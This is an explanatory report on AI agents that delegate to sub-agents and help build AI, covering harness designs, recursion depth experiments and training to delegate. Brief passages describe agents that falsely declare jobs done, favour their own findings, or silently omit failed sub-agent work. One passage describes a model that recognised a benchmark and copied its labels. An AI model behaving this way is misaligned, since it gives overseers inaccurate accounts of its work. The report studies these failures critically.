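# AI systems that use AI: sub-agents, self-built tools and human supervision

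## What it means for an AI system to use AI

An AI system can use AI in two ways. While working on a task, it can start other AI systems, give them parts of the task and collect the results. For instance, a program that repairs software may send three copies of itself to read three parts of the code. An AI system can also help build AI, by writing code or running experiments that go into the next version of a system. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gives a rough idea of how fast both practices arrived. Until about 2025, the company's staff copied short snippets from a chatbot into their text editors. Now its agents run code themselves and "delegate hours of work to other agents".

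### Model, agent, harness

In this field, a model is a trained neural network that takes in text and puts out text. Its weights, the numbers set by training, determine how it continues any given text. The model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* shows the sentence "tiktoken is great!" split into six tokens, three for "tiktoken" and three for the rest. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens equal about 75 English words.

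The context window is the amount of text, in tokens, that a model can work with at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the documentation page for the company's most capable model, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. That input limit is roughly 690,000 words, more than *War and Peace*. The window matters because it holds everything a model can draw on apart from its weights. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a model has no memory between calls and no loop, so it answers one prompt and stops.

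An agent is a model in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a single request through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. Ordinary software assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that specifies a tool and what to do with it. In this case it is a command to print the README. The model cannot run the command itself, so the software runs it, adds the file's contents to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt to the model. The loop repeats until the model returns an ordinary message with no tool call, such as "I added the diagram". This basic loop has no step that checks whether the diagram is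 any good.

The whole prompt goes back to the model each round, so if every round adds *k* tokens, the model reads about *kn*²/2 tokens over *n* rounds. A hundred rounds of 1,000 tokens come to about five million, although the prompt itself never exceeds 100,000. Codex avoids most of that computation by reusing the work it has already done on the unchanged part of the prompt, but the prompt still grows, and a long job can fill the context window. The software then replaces the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that this can lose instructions from early in the conversation. A sub-agent, an agent that another agent starts for part of its task, takes up less of the parent's window because it works in its own and returns only its result.

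The harness is the part of the system that is ordinary software. In the glossary for its coding agent, Anthropic writes, "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." The harness supplies access to files, the ability to run commands, the rules on what needs a person's permission, and the loop.

People disagree about what a harness includes. In its strict usage, Hugging Face reserves the word for the part that calls the model and handles its tool calls, and uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) instead defines a harness by its purpose, which is to give the model the context it needs at every step and nothing misleading. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) gives the most demanding definition, with four conditions: a loop in which each step depends on the result of the last, tools that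 can change something outside the model, active selection of what enters the context window, and at least one control that works regardless of the model's behavior. The fourth condition is debatable, because a loop with tools and no controls can still delete files, and most people would call it an agent, though a badly built one. The broad sense, in which the harness is everything in the agent except the model, works best for asking what an AI system changes when it changes itself, because any change is then to either the weights or the harness.

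The harness, the software surrounding a model, can greatly affect the model's performance, but sometimes it hardly matters. In *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, Pan, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model. On a set of long command-line jobs, it succeeded on 36.0 percent of tasks inside a specialised harness and on 57.3 percent inside Codex with roughly 600 words of written instructions. Some of that gap may reflect a poor fit between harness and model, since the specialised harness came from an automated process that used another company's model. On a test of desktop work, three versions of a harness scored within two points of one another. The harness is also getting harder to separate from the model because developers now train models with particular harnesses, as *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out.

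### Recursion, in programs and in AI

Recursion is a term from programming. A recursive function is one that calls itself, and a good example is a function that measures how much space a folder takes up on a disk. It adds up the files in the folder. For every folder inside that one it calls itself, waits for the number that comes back, and adds that too:

size(folder) = total of its files + total of size(subfolder) over all its subfolders

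Suppose a folder called Photos holds 5 MB of loose files and two folders, 2024 and 2025. The 2024 folder holds 30 MB of files. The 2025 folder holds 20 MB of files and a folder called Italy, which holds another 40 MB. When the function is called on Photos, it calls itself on 2024 and 2025, and the call on 2025 leads to one on Italy. Italy has no folders inside it, so the function returns 40 without calling itself, which is known as the base case. The call on 2025 can then return 60, the call on 2024 returns 30, and the call on Photos adds both to its own 5 and returns 95. If a faulty link made a folder contain itself, the function would never reach a base case, and the calls would pile up until the computer ran out of memory.

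An agent that starts another agent works similarly: it passes down a task, waits, and gets a result. But the folder function is sure to stop on any ordinary disk, because each call receives a smaller part of a finite set of folders, while nothing guarantees that a sub-agent's task is smaller or easier than its parent's. The calls end when a model's output contains no further delegation, or when the harness enforces a limit. The result is also less reliable than the 40 from the Italy folder, which is exactly right, because a sub-agent usually returns a written summary that may leave out something important.

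*Recursion in operation* means that an AI system calls AI systems while doing a task. *Recursion in development* means that AI helps build AI systems, for example by working on its own harness or a successor model. The two differ in what remains afterward and in how long they take.

| | What changes in the AI system | Usual time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursion in operation | Nothing lasting | Minutes or hours | A coding agent sends a sub-agent to search a large body of code |
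| Recursion in development, on the harness | Prompts, tools, files, permissions or the loop | Minutes to weeks | An agent rewrites a tool that it will use in later tasks |
| Recursion in development, on the weights | The weights, usually those of a new model | Months, a model generation | Engineers train the next model with code that the current one wrote |

When a sub-agent finishes a job, the files it edited stay edited, but the job leaves no lasting change in the AI system itself. The sub-agent's context window is no longer in use, and the model's weights are the same as before.

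Operation and development overlap slightly. With Claude Code's auto memory feature, the agent writes notes during ordinary work, and the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of their index at the start of every later session. A ten-minute repair can therefore leave the harness slightly changed. By the definition above, this is recursion in development on a very small scale.

Recursion in development is also a much weaker idea than recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI that then does the next round of building. Recursion in development does not require that the result be better, that the process repeat, or that it run without human involvement. The distinction matters because companies use the term "recursive self-improvement" loosely. According to *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, a September 2026 Associated Press report in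 the Los Angeles Times, some companies apply it to any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, and others only to a fully autonomous process.

### Cases that test the definitions

A model that calls a calculator does not count as AI using AI, because a calculator is an ordinary program that gives the same answer to the same sum every time. To the calling agent, however, a calculator and a sub-agent look almost alike, since in both cases it sends text in a fixed format and gets text back. The test harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), for example, includes commands to start, list, wait for and end sub-agents in the same set of tools as reading a file or searching the web. The difference is that a sub-agent can itself reason, use tools and start further sub-agents. If a search tool uses a model to summarise web pages, a call to that tool counts as recursion in operation, even if the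 user does not know the model is there.

A model that calls a smaller, different model is also an AI system using AI. This is not recursion in the strict sense, because the model isn't calling itself. Self-calls raise their own problems, since a copy shares its parent's blind spots. For most questions about control and error, however, the important fact is that one trained model acts on text another wrote, whether or not their weights match. Calling a smaller model that only sorts a sentence into one of two categories is a borderline case, but it still counts. Pan and colleagues treat a single model call as the limiting case of an agent, one that may answer once and take no action.

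A program that asks one model for ten answers and takes a vote does not count as an AI system using AI. No call leads to another, and the person who wrote the program fixed the number of calls in advance. OpenAI offers a setting on some models that returns several answers to one request. An agent loop on its own does not count either, because it calls the model repeatedly but never starts a second loop inside the first, which programmers call iteration. An agent that starts ten sub-agents on the same problem in the middle of a task and compares their answers does count, because this is recursion.

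When an engineer accepts a line of code that an AI suggests, whether this counts as recursion depends on what the code is for. In a web shop's software it is neither kind of recursion, but in the program that trains the next model it is recursion in development, even though the suggestion tool is not an agent by Macedo's test and a person approved the line. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, similarly told readers of the Los Angeles Times that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. Some will find this reading too generous, since it implies that recursion in development has been going on for years without dramatic results. But the alternative is to require some degree of autonomy, and nobody has found an obvious place to draw that line. It seems better to count the case and then ask how much of the work the AI did.

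The last case contains no AI. A compiler is a program that translates human-readable source code into instructions a machine can run. Programmers often write a compiler in the same language that it translates, so it can translate its own source. This is the clearest model of what recursion in development might look like, although it fits neither definition of recursion above. For example, an engineer might add a method for producing faster programs to the compiler's source. The old compiler translates this source into a new compiler, which produces fast programs but is itself slow because the old one produced it. When the new compiler translates the same source, the result is a compiler that is also fast. A third pass changes nothing. The builders of GCC, a widely used compiler, rely on this when they have it compile itself in three stages and check that the last two results match. Applying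 the compiler to itself gives one extra gain, and any further gain requires someone to edit the source.

### From compilers to sub-agents

Compilers have compiled themselves since at least 1962, when Tim Hart and Mike Levin at MIT wrote a compiler for the language Lisp in Lisp itself and used an existing Lisp interpreter to run it on its own source code.

Language models began to be used this way in the spring of 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. Toran Bruce Richards published AutoGPT, a program that took a goal from the user, had the model propose a next step, carried it out and fed the result back. One of its commands opened a second conversation with a model and gave it a task, a crude form of recursion in operation. Yohei Nakajima's BabyAGI kept a list of tasks and used the model to carry out the top one, add new tasks based on the result and reorder the list. The first version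 of BabyAGI could only produce text about its tasks, so it would not meet Macedo's condition on tools. Both programs drew a great deal of attention, but users soon found that AutoGPT in particular tended to get stuck in loops. Neither was a strong product, but later systems kept the design, and better models made it useful.

Since 2025, sub-agents have been a standard part of coding products. Claude Code, which Anthropic launched as a research preview in February 2025, now comes with several built-in sub-agents, including one for exploring code and one for planning. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and identified delegation to sub-agents as a distinct, emerging tool. It is less clear how much people use sub-agents. Rombaut cites a survey of 2,926 code repositories that found developers rarely set up their own, but the survey would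 not count those that a product starts unprompted.

By default, AutoGPT waited for the user to approve each command before running it. This fitted the way most people then thought about supervising AI, in which one person worked with one AI system and checked each output before it had any effect.

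## How an agent starts a sub-agent and uses its result

AutoGPT's command for opening a second conversation with a model has since become a tool that the model calls like any other. *Orchestral AI* (2026) describes a software library in which a sub-agent is a tool that contains another agent.

### One delegation from start to finish

*How Agents Manage Other Agents* (2026) gives a typical example. A user asks a coding agent to review a proposed change to a program for security problems. The agent could do the review itself, but its model instead delegates the work by outputting a tool call. The call specifies the task (review the change, focusing on the code that handles logins), the type of agent (a security reviewer) and the tools that agent may use (one to read files and one to search code).

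The harness opens a new context window and puts in the reviewer's standing instructions, the descriptions of the two tools and the task, but not the parent's conversation with the user. It then runs the usual agent loop until the model returns an ordinary message, and copies that message into the parent's window as the result of the tool call. In the example, the message lists two faults: one part of the server fails to check login tokens, and a login cookie lacks a protective setting.

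The parent receives only the sub-agent's report, not the files it opened, its failed searches or its reasoning. This keeps the parent's context window small. A harness may save a record of the sub-agent's work for people to inspect, but the parent's model works only from the report. The parent therefore can't discover that a sub-agent misunderstood the task until the report arrives, and it may miss the mistake even then, because a competent report on the wrong question looks much like a good one.

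### What the parent has to choose

According to *AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a parent agent has to choose a sub-agent's task, context, tools and model. The task includes the conditions for success. The context is whatever the parent already knows that the sub-agent will need. Together, the task and context make up the brief, the text from which the sub-agent works. The tools and model determine what the sub-agent can do. In the paper's system, the parent can only delegate or finish, and it has no tools of its own for working with files or the web. After each delegation, it receives a summary, any files or references the sub-agent produced, and the error messages if the attempt failed. It can delegate up to ten times.

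Ruan and colleagues compared three policies for how much context a parent agent passes to a sub-agent, using 50 questions from GAIA, a test that calls for web searches, file handling and several steps of reasoning. Sub-agents received either the task alone, the parent's entire context, or a selection that the parent made. The published averages are 86, 84 and 96 percent. However, the scores for each difficulty level in the same table work out to 42, 42 and 46 correct answers, which is 84, 84 and 92 percent. The selection scored highest either way, but a lead of four questions in 50 could easily be luck. It is still plausible that selecting context helps, because a sub-agent given only the task lacks what earlier steps found, and one given the entire context gets the useful part mixed with a lot of irrelevant text.

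The choice of parent made a much larger difference. On the full set of 165 questions, the system scored 80.0 percent with Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, as both parent and sub-agent. With Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model, as parent and the same sub-agents, the score fell to 57.0 percent. Training the small model on about 2,000 recorded runs of delegation raised the score to 68.5 percent. Poor briefs probably explain only part of the drop, since the parent also decides how to split the question and when to stop. The trained model made 56 percent more attempts than the untrained one.

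The cost depends mostly on which model the sub-agents use. A question cost $0.79 on average with Gemini 3 Flash and $0.14 with DeepSeek-V3.2, though the score with DeepSeek-V3.2 was 67.9 percent. Ruan and colleagues also let the parent choose a model for each sub-agent. After another model had rewritten the parent's instructions over several rounds, this approach scored 75.2 percent at $0.57 per question. That is a reasonable compromise, but the score was lower than with Gemini 3 Flash for every sub-agent.

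Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that, in early versions of the Claude chatbot's research feature, parent agents wrote briefs as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent then researched the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic responded by having the parent give every sub-agent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. The limits matter because a sub-agent without information about the others cannot tell which part of the work they are doing.

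### Forty files

Sub-agents can save space in the parent's window. Suppose an agent has to check 40 files of 15,000 tokens each for faults. If it reads them all, they take up 600,000 tokens of its window, about two thirds of the input limit of GPT-6 Astra. It could instead start one sub-agent per file, each with a 500-token brief and a 500-token report. Each sub-agent then processes 16,000 tokens, or 640,000 in total, but the parent holds only the briefs and reports, which come to 40,000 tokens. A compromise is to start four sub-agents and give each ten files.

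| | No sub-agents | 40 sub-agents, one file each | 4 sub-agents, ten files each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the parent's window | 600,000 | 40,000 | 4,000 |
| Tokens the sub-agents process | 0 | 640,000 | 604,000 |
| Report tokens per file | none | 500 | 50 |
| Pairs of files that one agent sees together | 780 | 0 | 180 |

These figures leave out the model's reasoning, as well as the standing instructions and tool descriptions that every new window needs. They also leave out rereading, and counting it would favour delegation. By the formula *kn*²/2, an agent that opens 40 files one after another reads about 12 million tokens in total, though reusing earlier computation avoids most of the repeated work. A sub-agent that reads one file and stops does very little rereading.

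The last row of the table matters when a fault lies between two files. For example, one file of a web shop's software might return prices in cents, while another adds a delivery fee in dollars. Each file is fine on its own. Forty sub-agents can each correctly report no fault, and the shop will still charge five cents for a delivery that costs five dollars. The parent can't notice the fault because neither file's report mentions the unit.

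Checking every pair of files would catch this, but forty files make 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs. At 31,000 tokens per pair, the sub-agents would process about 24 million tokens, and the briefs and reports would put 780,000 tokens into the parent's window, more than the 600,000 in the files. Asking each sub-agent to list the units and formats of its file's inputs and outputs uses fewer tokens, but catches only the kinds of mismatch that someone thought of when writing the brief. The parent can also check only the pairs of files that call each other's code, if it can identify them. A single agent with all the files in its window at least has both lines there, though it may still fail to connect them.

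An agent can keep its context window small without a sub-agent. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Spine*, followed a coding agent as it moved Nushell, a command-line program, to a new version. In one stage, the parent agent tried 14 times to start a sub-agent, ran into a limit on three of those attempts, and made 12 calls just to wait for results. In their alternative, a single agent marks where a subtask begins and ends, and the harness then replaces the subtask's details in the window with its result. On a test of long coding jobs, this method completed 19 of 98 stages, against 17 for a version that delegated subtasks to sub-agents, and it cost 73.7 percent less. The two-stage difference means little, but the cost difference is hard to dismiss, even though the method's inventors ran the test. It suggests that delegation needs some further justification, such as work that can run in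 parallel.

### Designs in shipped products

Five of the 13 open-source coding agents that Rombaut examined let the model start sub-agents explicitly, and their designs differ in how they divide control. His comparison describes their code as of early 2026, and these products change quickly.

Codex CLI, the command-line version of OpenAI's agent, leaves the most decisions to the model. The model has tools to start a sub-agent (spawn_agent), send it more text (send_input), resume it later (resume_agent), wait for it (wait) and close it (close_agent). The model decides when to use each tool, but the harness removes the tools from agents beyond a set depth of delegation.

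In OpenCode, the model chooses from fixed specialist roles for building, planning, exploring or general work, and the harness determines what each specialist may do. The exploring agent, for example, has tools for reading but by default none for editing. It can still change files, however, because it has access to the command line.

Gemini CLI, from Google, gives each sub-agent a maximum number of turns and a deadline. When time runs out, the sub-agent gets one last turn to produce output, so the parent may receive partial findings instead of nothing. None of the other designs in Rombaut's comparison has this final turn. In OpenHands, a delegation passes through the same event log as every other action, so it automatically appears in the system's history. Cline has two simple tools, one to start a new task and one to use sub-agents.

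Rombaut had to leave out Claude Code because Anthropic does not publish its source code. Ruan and colleagues describe Claude Code's sub-agents as specialists, usually set up in advance by people, with their own context windows, instructions and tool permissions. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude decides turn by turn what to start next when it uses ordinary sub-agents, and every result goes into a context window.

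### Waiting, or carrying on

In the simplest design, the parent's loop stops at the tool call and resumes when the sub-agent's report comes back. A harness can instead return an identifier immediately and leave the sub-agent running in the background while the parent does other work. When the sub-agent finishes, the harness inserts the report into the parent's conversation. In the sample exchanges in *How Agents Manage Other Agents*, such a report arrives as a user message, just as a person's instructions do.

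Separate tools for starting and waiting give the parent more control over the timing. In another of these exchanges, the parent starts one sub-agent to rewrite a program's login code and a second to update the tests for that code, reads a specification in the meantime, and then waits for both. Sub-agents that run side by side take as long as the slowest one, so three that need two, three and ten minutes finish in ten minutes instead of the fifteen they would take one after another. Their tasks also have to be independent, which makes the login example risky, because the right tests depend on how the other sub-agent writes the new code.

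### Delegation by a script

If the parent delegates forty files with a separate tool call for each, it makes forty calls, and all forty reports enter its context window. In late May 2026, Anthropic released another method for Claude Code, called dynamic workflows. The parent writes a JavaScript program, and the harness runs it in the background. In the program, agent() starts one sub-agent, pipeline() starts one for each item in a list, and parallel() runs several at once and waits for all of them to finish. The program stores the reports in variables, and only the final answer enters the parent's context window.

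For the forty files, the program would start forty sub-agents, collect their reports, and pass all 20,000 tokens of them to one more sub-agent to summarize. The parent's context would then contain the program and the summary, perhaps 2,000 tokens instead of 40,000. The forty sub-agents would still process a total of 640,000 tokens.

Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) argues for scripts because agents that work for a long time in one context window have three failings. They stop early and declare the job done, for example after 35 of the 50 items in a security review. They favour their own findings when checking them. They also lose details of the original instructions each time the harness summarises the conversation. A script can loop through every item and send each finding to a different sub-agent for checking. In *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, Tuggle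 and Chan (2026) use "verifier" and "skeptic" sub-agents in this way to compare the claims in a draft investor update with source documents. This approach is sensible, but the advice comes from the company that sells the product, and *A harness for every task* gives no figures for how often the failings occur or how far scripts reduce them. It does warn that workflows often use more tokens.

A script can also leave out a failed sub-agent's work without warning. If a sub-agent hits an error it cannot recover from, agent() returns an empty value instead of a report, and the sample program in Anthropic's documentation drops empty values. A program written this way could be given 40 files, check 39, and produce a summary that doesn't mention the missing one. In Anthropic's ready-made workflow for research questions, by contrast, the final report lists a claim as unverified if the sub-agents that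 should check it break down. A program can also require reports in a fixed format, in which case the harness gives a sub-agent five attempts to comply before the call fails. This ensures that the report has an entry for every question, though the entry may still be wrong.

The plan is written out as a program that people can read, which is an advantage over turn-by-turn delegation. Depending on the permission settings, Claude Code shows the user the planned phases before the run and lets them inspect the full program. The user can also save the program and run it again. The harness blocks the clock and random numbers inside the program, so that a run restarted after an interruption makes the same calls and can reuse finished reports. A saved program is a lasting addition to the harness, so it is recursion in development, on the same small scale as the notes that Claude Code keeps between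 sessions.

### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic also published figures for its research feature. A lead agent receives the user's question, makes a plan and saves it outside its context window, because the harness cuts off text beyond 200,000 tokens. The lead agent typically starts three to five sub-agents at once, which search the web, assess what they find and report back. It then decides whether to start another round. When it has enough information, a separate agent goes through the documents and the finished report to add citations. Early versions sometimes started 50 sub-agents for a simple question, so Anthropic added rules to the prompt: one agent with three to ten tool calls for a plain fact, two to four sub-agents for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research.

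The lead agent waits for every sub-agent in a round to finish, so one slow search can delay the whole system. It also cannot correct sub-agents while they run. Running sub-agents and their tool calls in parallel still cut the time for complex questions by up to 90 percent.

On the company's own test, the system, with Claude Opus 4 leading sub-agents that ran the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 percent. One task was to find all board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 stock index. The single agent ran its searches one at a time and failed, while the lead agent divided the companies among sub-agents and got the answer.

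The 90.2 percent is a relative gain, and Anthropic does not give the two scores used to calculate it. A rise from 10 to 19 percent would fit, and so would a rise from 42 to 80 percent. The questions aren't public either, so nobody outside the company can repeat the test or see how many of them resemble the board members question, which is almost ideal for parallel search. Anthropic says it began with about 20 questions and later had a model grade hundreds of answers, but it does not say how many questions the 90.2 percent figure is based on. It found that the model's grades agreed well with human judgement, but it was people who noticed that early versions of the system tended to choose websites written to rank high in search engines over academic papers.

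The two sides of the comparison probably also used very different numbers of tokens. In Anthropic's data, agents use about four times as many tokens as chats, and systems with several agents use about fifteen times as many, so a system like this one uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. In Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. Much of the 90.2 percent gain may therefore come from using more tokens. Whether several agents beat one agent that uses the same number of tokens is a separate question. Anthropic's advice on where to use such systems has also changed. In June 2025, it considered most coding a poor fit because few parts of it can run in parallel, but in its current documentation it suggests dynamic workflows for converting 500 files.

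### Sub-agents and peers

Some sub-agents continue after their first report. In Codex, the parent can send a sub-agent further instructions. *How Agents Manage Other Agents* describes a researcher sub-agent that gathers sources for an article and later, with those sources still in its window, checks a writer sub-agent's draft. Everything the two exchange passes through the parent. Cloudflare's *Sub-agents*, the documentation for a programming toolkit, describes sub-agents that last even longer and have their own databases. Stopping one of them also stops any sub-agents below it. However, Cloudflare uses the word "sub-agent" loosely. The one in its opening example sends a query to a web address and returns the answer without using a model, so it is an ordinary program by this report's definitions.

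Peer agents send messages to one another directly. In the last pattern in *How Agents Manage Other Agents*, a main agent starts a planner, an implementer and a reviewer, tells the planner who its teammates are, and waits. The three then coordinate the work among themselves, and only the planner reports back. All three are sub-agents of the main agent but peers to one another. "Sub-agent" and "peer" therefore describe the relationship between two agents, and the same agent can be both.

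A main agent with ten sub-agents has ten connections, and all the messages pass through its own context window. If the sub-agents can also message each other, there are another 45 connections, and the main agent sees none of those messages unless they are forwarded to it. Agents in such teams can message the wrong agent, fail to report that they have finished, or edit the same file at the same time. Two of them can also wait for each other indefinitely, which looks the same to the main agent as two agents working.

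## Agents that call copies of themselves, and how deep they can go

Most of the agent trees described so far have a depth of 1, meaning the parent starts sub-agents but they don't start their own. If sub-agents could delegate too, a system might handle a task of almost any size by splitting it until every piece was easy. Several groups have tested this since 2025. One level of delegation often helped, but results for deeper trees conflict. Deeper trees also need something to stop them from growing.

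### A prompt that the model reads through code

An agent normally receives the user's whole prompt in its context window. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a harness that instead stores the prompt as a single variable in a Python session, which runs code piece by piece and keeps its variables between runs. The model receives only the prompt's length, its opening words and a note on how to read the rest.

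Suppose the prompt is a list of 3,000 short quiz questions, and the user wants to know how many of them ask for a place. A keyword search would miss many, so a model has to read every question. The root model could write this code:

```
labels = []
for batch in batches_of_100(prompt):
    labels += ask_model("Label each question by the kind of answer it wants", batch)
Final = labels.count("place")
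```

Each pass through the loop sends 100 questions to a model with a fresh context window, so the code makes 30 calls. Ordinary code then counts the labels. The harness adds the code and a short extract of its printed output to the root model's context window, and the root model can write more code in the next round. Once the code sets the variable Final, the harness returns that variable's contents to the user, so the answer can be longer than the model could write in one message.

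The root model's context window fills slowly under this design. GPT-5, the OpenAI model used in the main experiments, has a 272,000-token window. If each round adds 2,000 tokens, the window has room for 136 rounds, and each round can start any number of calls. An agent that delegates through ordinary tool calls has to write each brief separately. Anthropic's dynamic workflows also avoid this limit by using a script.

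Zhang and colleagues set a limit on how deep these calls can go. With a limit of 0, the model can write code, but the code can't call a model. With a limit of 1, the code can call a model that answers once and has no Python session. With a limit of 2, each called model gets a Python session, and its code can call a model in turn. A limit of 3 allows one more level.

### What each extra level added

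Zhang and colleagues used four tests. CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about large bodies of code. In BrowseComp-Plus, the system must answer each of 150 questions from 1,000 documents. OOLONG requires it to label nearly every line of a long list, as in the quiz example, and OOLONG-Pairs requires it to find all pairs of entries that meet some condition. GPT-5 was the root model, but the smaller and cheaper GPT-5-mini handled the calls below it, so strictly speaking GPT-5 was not calling itself.

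| | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Depth limit 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Depth limit 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Depth limit 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Depth limit 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus, most of the gain came without any delegation. GPT-5 alone scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents run to at least six million tokens and don't fit in its context window. Putting the documents in a Python variable raised the score to 88.0 with no sub-calls. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 94.0 when given the documents as a file, higher than any of the recursive versions.

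The first level of delegation raised the score on OOLONG by 20 points. Two further levels added two points, or one question out of 50. This is unsurprising because a model has to read every line on this task, but only once.

OOLONG-Pairs is the best evidence for going deeper, because the score rises at every level, from 43.9 to 76.0. The average cost also stayed low, at $0.33 per question with a limit of 1 and $0.39 with a limit of 3. However, the test has only 20 questions, and raising the limit from 1 to 2 gives the sub-calls their own Python session. Part of the improvement could therefore come from exact counting and sorting rather than from delegation. It is also unclear why this task would need depth, since a good program would label every entry once and then form the pairs in ordinary code.

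The CodeQA scores of 58, 62, 66 and 58 look like noise. They are all even, as they would be if the test had 50 questions, and a four-point difference would then be only two questions.

Results were much less favourable with Qwen3-Coder, a large open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It scored 48.0 on OOLONG with a depth limit of 1, 26.0 with 2 and 32.0 with 3. On CodeQA it did best with no sub-calls, scoring 66.0, and fell to 44.0 with a limit of 3. Zhang and colleagues put this down to syntax errors. Qwen3-Coder often wrote code that failed to run, and its sub-calls made the same mistakes once they also had to write code. But its score on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 44.7 to 68.0 when the limit went from 1 to 2, so syntax errors can't fully explain the results.

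### Wang's reproduction

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated part of the experiment with two other open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. Wang worked from an earlier version of the original paper, which had left deeper recursion to future work, and added a depth of 2. At that depth, DeepSeek v3.2's score on OOLONG fell from 42.1 to 33.7 and Kimi K2's fell from 60.0 to 55.0.

These differences are small. Wang ran each condition once, on 20 questions, and the drop equals less than two questions for DeepSeek v3.2 and exactly one for Kimi K2. But Kimi K2 scored 86.6 without any recursive harness, and its loss of more than 26 points at depth 1 is harder to attribute to chance. The texts were at most about 65,000 tokens long, so Kimi K2 could read them directly, and the harness complicated an easy task.

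DeepSeek v3.2 scored zero on OOLONG on its own and 42.1 at depth 1, but the zero came from the format of its answers. Wang checked the output and found that the model had worked out the answers but wrapped them in long explanations, while the scoring program accepted only a form such as "Answer: number". The gain is therefore weak evidence that recursion improves the model's reasoning. Format errors also affect some of the recursive runs. In one, Kimi K2 computed a count of five and then returned the line of Python that would have printed it.

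Wang's most convincing results are the running times. On a simple search for one phrase hidden in a long text, DeepSeek v3.2 alone took 3.6 seconds on average and got every question right. At depth 1 it took 89.3 seconds and got 85 percent right, and at depth 2 it took 344.5 seconds and got 70 percent right. Token use fell slightly between depths 1 and 2, so the extra time at depth 2 did not come from processing more text. Part of it probably came from Zhang and colleagues' implementation, which makes its calls one after another. In some of Wang's logged runs, the model also kept making new calls to check answers it already had.

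One of the wrong answers shows how a task's meaning can be lost in a sub-call. The question asked for the "special magic numbers" in the text, which the test's designers had planted there. At depth 2, DeepSeek v3.2 answered 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126. Physicists call these magic numbers because atomic nuclei with that many protons or neutrons are unusually stable, so the answer is reasonable for a model that never saw the text.

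### Copies with a full set of tools

In Zhang and colleagues' design, a sub-call at depth 1 has no tools. Lumer, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, instead tested giving each sub-agent the whole harness, including files, a command line, web search and the ability to start its own sub-agents. The parent agent uses tool calls to delegate up to five items and writes a script to delegate more. In one example, the script starts one sub-agent for each of a document's 1,772 labelled entries, which are spread over 536,000 tokens.

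On 199 questions from a version of OOLONG with texts of up to four million tokens, this harness scored 81.36 percent with GPT-5. Codex with the same model had scored 71.75 percent, largely because it searched for text patterns instead of having a model read each entry. Lumer and colleagues attribute the difference to the harness.

That conclusion goes a little too far, because Lumer and colleagues took the Codex score from an earlier paper instead of running Codex again, so the two systems may also have differed in prompts and settings. Their 95 percent confidence interval for the gain is 4.2 to 14.8 points, but they calculated it as if the Codex score were exact. The recursive harness probably does score higher, but they didn't measure how many tokens it used, and hundreds of sub-agents could easily use many times as many as a single Codex agent.

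The experiment also provides almost no evidence about depth. The harness allowed three levels, but Lumer and colleagues did not compare different limits or report how many levels the runs used. A single level with many sub-agents would be enough to explain the result.

Much of this evidence rests on OOLONG, whose data are public. Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) found in *LCM* that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised the data. In one run, the model matched all 3,182 questions in the text to the published dataset and took the count from the dataset's labels. Ehrlich and Blackman removed such runs from their results. A model that remembers the labels can score well without reading every line, with or without recursion, which makes small differences between harnesses even harder to interpret.

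### Training a model to delegate

All of these experiments used models with little or no training in delegation. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) trained models to delegate using reinforcement learning, which makes a model's actions more likely when they lead to a high reward. The same model runs at every position in the agent tree, so training has to teach it both to delegate well and to carry out delegated tasks well.

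Every agent in the tree receives its own reward:

*R* = *s* + λ × (average *s* of the sub-agents it started)

Here *s* is the agent's success on its own task, from 0 to 1, and λ sets the size of a bonus for delegating well. If λ = 0.4 and three of an agent's four sub-agents succeed, the agent's reward is 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.3 when it also completes its own task and 0.3 when it fails. An agent that succeeds without delegating gets 1.

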